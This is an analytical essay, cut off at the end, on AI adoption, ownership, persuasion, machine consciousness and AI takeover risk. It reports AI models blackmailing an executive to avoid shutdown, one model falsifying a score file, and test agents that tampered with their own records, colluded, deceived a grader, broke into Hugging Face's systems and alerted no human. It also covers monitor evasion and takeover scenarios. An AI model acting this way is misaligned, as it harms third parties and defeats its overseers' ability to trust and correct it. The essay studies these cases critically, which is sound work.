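ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, roughly one in seven people worldwide. Firms adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reported that the share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising at half a point a month, it would reach 50% in just under five years. Electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920, so AI is spreading faster than electricity did, even among firms.

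Profits have changed least. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Workers can adopt an invention quickly while their organization changes slowly. In a hypothetical insurance company, clerks start using a chatbot on Monday, and by Friday each letter to a customer takes ten minutes instead of thirty. A claim still takes three weeks, because it spends most of that time waiting for an assessor and then for a manager's signature. To settle claims in three days, the company would have to change who can approve them, persuade its regulator that the new process is fair, and agree who pays when the software makes a mistake. The clerks, who didn't need permission to start using the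 chatbot, can't make these changes themselves.

AI may still be useful to firms despite McKinsey's flat figure, which measures how many firms report an effect, not how large the effect is. Some savings may also go to customers as lower prices. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in competitive fields such as law, both sides can use AI to produce more documents without society gaining much. Electric motors had little effect on productivity for decades, so it is also too early to judge AI's effect.

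The numbers support the claim that use, adoption by firms and profit move at different speeds. But firms that make AI can adopt it much faster than the average firm. Anthropic's engineers could hand most of their coding to AI so quickly because they build the tool, use it, and can change their procedures without waiting for a customer or regulator. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to slow AI's self-improvement directly, though AI companies need customers' money to buy chips.

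### Who owns what an AI system invents?

An inventor normally benefits from an invention by patenting it, which lets the owner stop others from making or selling it for about twenty years. An AI system cannot patent an invention. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by applying for patents on a drinks container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor and said it had produced both without him.

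In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that "individual" in American patent law means a human being, so Thaler's machine, DABUS, could not be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in December 2023 and also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine. Neither court decided whether DABUS had invented anything. South Africa granted Thaler a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves a patent, and Thaler was still the owner.

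In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses one can be the inventor if they conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and complete idea of it. If the AI system supplied the whole idea, nobody can validly patent the invention in the United States. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate what their staff contributed, and the office generally presumes that applicants have named the right inventors.

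Companies can also profit without a patent, by keeping a design secret or by selling the product before anyone copies it. An AI system can't do either for itself, because the law treats it as property, and property cannot own a bank account or sign a contract. Under current rules, the money an AI system's inventions make goes to the people and companies that own the system. If rentosertib reaches the market, for example, Insilico Medicine will receive the income.

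### Control without ownership

Ownership does not guarantee control, however. A company could own a factory and hold a patent while an AI agent with access to its accounts and email directed its spending. The directors would remain legally responsible, but if they approved every suggestion without reading it, the agent would in practice be making the decisions.

An early example dates from 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the money, which the chatbot could not legally own. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow a company with no human members, whose founding agreement binds it to follow a program's decisions. Other scholars think courts would refuse to recognise such a company or dissolve it.

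The law therefore prevents an AI system from owning anything, but not from influencing people who own things. The system would need people to cooperate, so it matters how persuasive AI is.

### Can AI out-persuade people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The best evidence so far comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of them, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with volunteers who had chatted about something unrelated.

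| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | How much further AI shifted opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI models that had beaten them and saw what the models would have written in their place.

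The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the coached debaters did as well as the models. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness matters in few tasks and that people were already close to the limit in persuasion, so this result counts against part of their reasoning.

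In the fourth experiment, volunteers received a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of a pound costs little and many people are glad to do it, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said of similar tests. The result does not refute the prediction, because persuading an engineer to hand over a password could be far harder.

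The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted volunteers from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, or whether AI would persuade as well face to face or against a friend the listener trusts.

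More worryingly, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and the volunteers could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Audiences may therefore be poor at catching false claims from persuasive AI, which would leave more of the responsibility with the companies that build and deploy it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a political argument had equal access to the same model, its developer could favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

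## Would an AI system act for its own benefit, and would it have to wake up first?

A company that owns a persuasive AI system can use it for the company's ends. An AI system can also pursue a goal, and gather power to reach that goal, without being conscious. In the popular story, it wakes up before it starts to serve its own ends. By late 2026 AI systems had faked results, threatened blackmail in tests and broken into another company's computers, though no known case clearly shows one acting for its own benefit.

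### Consciousness, goals and interests

"Waking up" can mean becoming conscious, acquiring goals, or acquiring interests. A being is conscious if it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. It has a goal if its actions tend to bring about a certain result and it changes those actions when something gets in the way. It has interests if things can go well or badly for it.

A thermostat has a very simple goal, though hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold. It compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off, and if somebody opens a window, it keeps the heating on for longer.

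A chess program pursues its goal much more flexibly. It considers its possible moves and the opponent's replies, estimates how good each resulting position is, and plays the move that leads to the best one. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, guided only by the result of each game. Nobody told it that queens are valuable, but it protects its queen because a player with a queen wins more often, and it gives the queen up when that leads to checkmate. We can predict its moves by assuming it wants to win, without supposing it would enjoy winning.

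The three things can also come apart in the other direction. A newborn baby has experiences and interests but cannot plan anything.

To reshape society for its own benefit, an AI system would need interests as well as goals. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have interests. Some think that only a being with experiences can be better or worse off, so an AI system without consciousness could not benefit from anything. Others think that a being benefits when it gets what it desires. On that view, AI systems might already have interests. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite an argument that current language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

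### Is any AI system conscious?

A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence that it has any, because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking at how systems work instead. They compiled a list of indicators based on what each of the main scientific theories of consciousness requires of a conscious system. The more indicators a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious. The method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some philosophers deny. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

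Several of the indicators come from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as a collection of specialists that mostly work without our awareness. According to the theory, we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a small shared "workspace". A system with a global workspace meets four conditions:

- It has many specialised parts that work in parallel.
- The workspace can hold only a little information at once.
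- All the parts receive what is in the workspace.
- The current contents influence what enters next.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has something similar. They looked for patterns of activity inside the model that make it more likely to produce a particular word later. Checking which patterns are active at each stage of processing gives them a list of words the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

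Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers replaced one of these patterns with another. When they asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the pattern for "spider" became active before Claude answered "8". When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6". They also replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match, so Claude was using the same stored concept in several kinds of reasoning.

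These patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and most of what Claude does doesn't use them. After the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but it almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps.

These experiments concern access consciousness, which means that a system can report information, reason with it and use it to guide its actions. As Anthropic acknowledges, they don't show phenomenal consciousness, which means that the system has experiences. One of Anthropic's results also weakens the evidence from Claude's descriptions of its inner life. When Anthropic removed the patterns, those descriptions became flat and mechanical, but so did Claude's descriptions of what an imaginary person was experiencing.

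How much the finding matters depends partly on the theory one starts with. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, think that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* (2026), they and their colleagues nevertheless list important differences between Claude and a human mind: Claude has no body, a conversation does not change its long-term connections, and its signals pass through the network in one direction instead of circulating as they do in a brain.

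Butlin, Long and two co-authors, writing in the same collection, call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness found by research on the internal workings of language models. But they remain very uncertain whether Claude has experiences, and they are not fully convinced that it has a workspace. The experiments show convincingly that Claude can use some of its internal information more flexibly than the rest, but that information might reach the rest of the model by many unrelated routes rather than through a shared workspace. The method also finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment, so it may miss some of what it is meant to measure.

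Anthropic was studying its own product, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on another model. We don't know whether any AI system has experiences, but knowing would do little to help us predict what such a system would do. A workspace helps a system plan whether or not it feels anything, and a conscious system could have harmless goals.

### Why a system without self-interest might seek power

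In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous if it were intelligent enough. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not win games afterwards. It would also have a reason to get more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers specifically counteracted them.

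The philosopher Nick Bostrom later stated this as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not automatically be kind or selfish. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same things, such as resources or staying switched on, because these help achieve nearly any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and AlphaZero's protection of its queen is a small example.

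*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument into mathematical form. In a small example of the main idea, an agent reaches a fork. The left branch leads to outcome A, and the right branch lets it choose between B, C and D. Each outcome is permanent. We don't know what the agent prefers, so we give the four outcomes different values at random.

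Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. All of them except A are on the right, so the agent goes right three times in four.

Now suppose that outcome A is being switched off. Three-quarters of the random preferences lead the agent to avoid it, although we never gave the agent any wish to survive. It does so only because its favourite outcome is usually one of the other three. With 999 outcomes on the right instead of three, it would avoid being switched off 99.9% of the time.

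Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by the value of the best outcome the agent can reach from there, averaged over many possible preferences. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 on the left, where the agent can reach only one outcome, and 0.75 on the right, where it can pick the best of three. Going right therefore gives the agent more power in this sense, and it usually also suits the agent's preferences.

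The proof does not depend on that particular way of choosing random values. If a set of values makes the agent go left, swapping the values of A and B makes it go right. Each set that favours the left can therefore be paired with a different one that favours the right, so at most half of all sets can favour the left. Turner and colleagues proved that similar tendencies exist in many larger environments, including ones where people can switch the agent off. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning values to the possible final situations make it best not to die straight away.

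The theorem applies only to an agent that plans perfectly, knows exactly what situation it is in, and cares about the long run. Real AI systems rarely find the best possible plan, and an agent that cares only about its next step has no general reason to keep its options open.

The theorem also counts all arrangements of values equally, but developers choose what to reward. If they give A a value of 2 and every other outcome at most 1, the agent always lets people switch it off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to specify good goals, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

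### Objections to the argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people with these fears confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Humans have both because our ancestors evolved in competition with one another, and he sees no reason why engineers would build that desire into a machine. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a revolt like the one in *R.U.R.*, but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose chess robot resists being switched off only because that would stop it from winning games.

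The philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems about power-seeking do not establish that AI systems would disempower humanity. In these theorems, power means having options, and an agent can often gain options without taking any away from people. Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when that would happen.

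Something can also be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. Almost everyone could use more money, but few people rob banks, because the robbery might fail and they care about other things. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* in drawing this distinction. Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, keep their present desires and keep more choices open, but he did not find all the instrumental goals that Bostrom expected. He thinks these tendencies only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

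How strongly an AI system desires power matters too. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI systems with countries, which seek power but do not usually try to destroy all their rivals. A country may care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere, and an AI system might too. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because countries have done enormous damage without trying to destroy everyone.

Even the tendency to preserve goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to do what the goal requires, because it no longer has the goal. If someone who wants to become a pianist takes a pill that removes the ambition, it isn't irrational for them to skip practice afterwards. The natural reply is that while they still wanted to play, they had a good reason not to take the pill. An agent that plans ahead could reason the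 same way about retraining scheduled for tomorrow.

The theory shows that a system could seek power without being conscious or selfish, but not how often real systems will do so, because their goals come from training rather than random selection.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic tested how 16 models from several companies would behave if they had a reason to act against their employer. In the best-known scenario, the model handled email for an invented company. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair.

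In most versions, the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new plans, so the model could have been defending that goal rather than itself. Anthropic therefore tried a version in which the replacement system would pursue the same goal, and some models still chose blackmail. This is probably the closest any of these tests came to showing self-preservation for its own sake.

The blackmail result is weak evidence that an AI system would act for its own benefit, because the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and put the compromising emails in plain view. A model trained on a lot of fiction may simply have continued the story in the obvious way. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test.

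Newer models appeared to do better. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempts blackmail in this scenario. But when the researchers read its internal patterns, they found "fake" and "fictional" among them before the model had written anything. When they switched off the patterns connected with recognising a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

The patterns for "threat" and "survival" also became active when the model read about the shutdown. That doesn't show that it wanted to survive, since anyone following the story would think of the same words. The blackmail results are now mainly of historical interest, but the later experiment still matters. It showed that a model can behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test, so good results do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

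In one case from Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the model faced no threat. Researchers asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that recorded the score. While it typed the false numbers, the pattern for "manipulation" was active. The model had pursued a higher score instead of the improvement the score was supposed to measure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

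In July 2026, AI agents did something similar on a far larger scale and outside a laboratory scenario. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be cut off from one another, and each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the specified way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

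METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents acted as they did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

On 8 July, some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, appointed coordinators and passed their notes to newer agents when they were running out of time.

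Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They tampered with the records of their own actions and experimented on the scoring process. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the answers they already had would have earned full marks.

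The attack grew out of this search. The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, because its computers might hold clues about the scoring program. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were inside the company's systems. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board in the hours before quickly joined in, and about 700 took part in total. The leading agents found little of use, and most of their runs ended early on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the following day.

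Hugging Face reported the intrusion a few days later without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI then said the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

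METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
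| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents acted mainly to understand the scoring program, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. Fortune (2026) describes the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR's account is more convincing on this point, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

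The agents usually recognised that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another objected when an agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to private data, so that agent dropped the plan. In the records it examined, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone.

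METR also found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. Their deception mostly targeted the scoring program and automatic security checks. But some gave harmless-looking descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

This evidence about motives has serious limits. METR did not have time to check the classifications behind the table. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Written reasoning may also leave things out, as Anthropic's experiments with Claude show. OpenAI, which gave the investigators access, could remove confidential details from their report.

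### Acting for itself or overdoing a task?

The Hugging Face agents looked more like students trying to cheat on an impossible exam than like rebels. OpenAI accurately describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set, but most of what they did was still directed at getting a passing score. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

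The best evidence against self-preservation is that agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of completing their task or end their run. These experiments tested the scoring process and gave the other agents useful information. Coordinators sometimes pressured agents to volunteer. One agent had a large budget left but believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing. It agreed to go ahead, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

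A student who only wants to pass would not behave that way either. Nobody had told the agents to help one another, and for many of them, doing so interfered with their assigned task. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training might explain this, because the models had learned to cooperate with other agents in some situations. If so, a useful habit carried over to a situation where it did harm. Agents that share a purpose nobody gave them are in one way more worrying than selfish ones, because people cannot count on them to compete with each other.

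One could object that a high score itself benefits a system trained to get high scores. If these agents have desires, and getting what one desires is enough to be better off, then an agent that cheats to pass a test does act for its own benefit. By that standard, so does a chess program that wants to win, which is not what people fear when they imagine machines remaking society for themselves.

Clearer evidence that an AI system acts for its own benefit would be a system that, in ordinary work and not only in a staged emergency, repeatedly gave up success at its tasks to keep itself running, or collected money and computing power that none of its tasks required. No public case from 2025 or 2026 meets that standard. The blackmail tests come closest on survival. The Hugging Face agents gathered login details and computing resources, but they did so to deceive the scoring program.

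Why the intruders broke in made little difference to Hugging Face, which had to remove them and reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. A hospital that lost its records because an agent was trying to raise its test score would be no better off than one attacked out of malice.

But it matters a great deal for prevention. Developers can remove impossible tasks, isolate agents properly and stop rewarding results that come from cheating. They can also act on early signs, which OpenAI failed to do, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These measures would work less well against a system with lasting aims of its own, because it would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

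## Could AI systems seize control deliberately?

AI systems could seize control deliberately only if they had lasting aims that conflict with what people want and could defeat the people who tried to stop them. Nobody had reported a system capable of this by December 2026, and AI companies could still halt their own training when something went wrong. The serious arguments that AI could take over concern more capable systems, and they differ in how much those systems would have to invent first.

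### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument as a list of premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that make plans, understand what they would gain from power, and outperform the best people at some activities that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. He estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

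| Premise | Probability | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
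| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. The numbers are his judgments, and the total is sensitive to them. Someone who instead gives 80% to each of the premises about unsafe systems, damage and permanent loss of power gets 25%. The list is useful mainly because people who disagree about the total can find out which premise they disagree about.

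His argument does not strictly require machines to invent anything. A system good enough at hacking or politics might gain a lot of power with existing technology. But it is hard to see how people could permanently lose power while they still ran the factories and power stations that the machines needed.

### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He considered only whether an attack would succeed, not why AI systems would attack. His answer depends on how many copies of a system its developer could run. He imagined a system, built around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely can do.

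1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ calculations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
3. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for one year.

That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies would not sleep. Training doesn't wear out the chips, so the developer could use them to run copies as soon as training ended. But it would have to pay for the computing again, and many of the copies might have nothing useful to do.

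Both inputs are rough guesses. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Developers already run copies in large numbers. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, though those agents could not do everything a remote worker can.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies work throughout the economy and mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. They gain a base that people can't easily shut down, either with help from human allies or by hiding their activity on a company's computers. Unless they could take over enough existing military equipment, they would have to design weapons and get somebody to make them.

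He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly. The comparison is imperfect because many people gain from a successful revolution, whereas nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover. That would give people a strong reason to unite against it, though they do not always unite against shared dangers.

### Superintelligence and *AI 2027*

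Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely much more on technological invention in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot reliably train a system to have the goals they intend, and that a superintelligent system with other goals would have a reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off or build a rival. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI system escapes from the company that made it, makes people dependent on it, and eventually creates technology that lets it do without them.

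When asked how a machine would win, Yudkowsky has often compared the contest to chess, where a beginner can't predict a champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win. However, both players in chess start with the same pieces, and a champion without a queen or rooks can lose to an ordinary club player. An AI system would start with no factories, laboratories or army. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it could acquire them by earning money and persuading people. That is possible, but it would take time and give people more chances to notice.

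Other people who take the danger seriously reject the certainty in the book's title. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that companies can build such systems safely.

*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes month by month how a takeover might happen. AI systems at a fictional American company automate AI research, and each generation helps build the next, until one secretly starts working toward its own goals. The company's researchers find evidence of this.

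The story then has two endings. In one, the leaders keep using the system because a Chinese rival is close behind. The system's successor gains political influence, and governments let it build robot factories. Once robots can run the economy, it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can understand better, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

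The first ending requires better successors, new factories and a new weapon. It also requires people to ignore a warning and then help build the machines' industry. The self-improvement in the story depends on AI speeding up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating, and the factories depend on robots far more capable than those of 2026.

Kokotajlo also worries about how few different systems there would be. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. About ten minds would then make almost all the important decisions, and the outcome would depend on their values.

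### Could any plan succeed?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study that tried to describe how AI could cause human extinction. His team set aside whether AI would want to kill everyone and considered nuclear war, disease and climate change as possible means. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. He adds that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

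The team found that an AI system could in principle cause human extinction with engineered diseases, or by deliberately releasing greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, but that either plan would be immensely difficult. The system would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the society that maintained it had collapsed.

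However, causing human extinction would be much harder than taking over. A system that controlled governments and armies would have taken over even if everyone survived, so it would not need to hunt down isolated communities. The study also considered only known dangers, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to invent new ones. Nobody can test that prediction in advance, and it assumes that the system could develop an unfamiliar weapon in secret, though physical inventions usually need many trials.

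Any takeover plan would have many steps, and alert opponents could interrupt each one. If a plan has ten steps and an AI system has an 80% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if it could fail unnoticed and try again, 20 independent attempts would give it about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The need for many steps therefore offers strong protection only if people notice failed attempts and respond.

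### Would other AI systems help defend people?

AI systems could also defend people. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It already uses AI to look for unauthorised behaviour during training, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

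Karnofsky replies that having several rival systems does not help if they cooperate against people. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, since the agents worked together and METR found none that alerted a person. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and we don't know whether systems from different companies would cooperate so readily. Systems with different goals might have good reasons to expose each other.

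It is also getting harder for defenders to see what models are doing. Monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which Pachocki says companies can depend on less and less. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether AI would take the form of powerful independent agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future with many AI services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. One might design a chip and another might check the design. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, but none would need long-term goals of its own. If he is right, machines could take over most invention without any of them being in a position to seize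 power.

The usual reply to Drexler is that customers want agents that can handle a whole project, and by 2026 companies were selling them. Drexler could answer that even these agents usually work on one task and then stop. But the Hugging Face agents also had limited tasks, yet they ended up working together. So giving each system a small job is not enough unless its developer can also keep it separate from the others.

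### Can an AI system copy itself?

A system that could spread copies of itself across the internet would be much harder to switch off. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate abilities such a system would need. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 groups when given the hardest versions.

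The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of five steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

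These results are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding doesn't show that Astra could survive on its own, since it would still need a steady supply of computing power that nobody noticed or cut off. But the finding does make the institute's caution about real conditions less reassuring than it was in 2025.

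### Stopping the training

AI companies halted or delayed parts of their work several times in the second half of 2026, which is the best evidence that people can still intervene.

| When in 2026 | What the company stopped or delayed | What continued or followed |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI: reward-based training of its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Some work resumed under tighter controls |
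| August | OpenAI: its largest planned run of reward-based training | Smaller runs continued, and the large one restarted on 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic: its riskier training environments, for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Other training continued |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Training resumed without internet access |
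| 28 September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | Smaller-scale research continued |

The Hugging Face attack led to OpenAI's July pause. In August the company slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests no leading AI company had done this before. Anthropic described its own summer restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

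Accounts of why OpenAI paused training in September differ. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said in October that the cause was instead a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet.

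In every case, the work stopped when people decided to stop it, and no company reported that a model had resisted. But none of these models is known to have had a plan to take over, so the pauses do not show that people could stop a model that had prepared for a shutdown.

They also came after the trouble had started. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This record is worrying if unnoticed failures would give a takeover plan a realistic chance.

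### Where Astra's computing went

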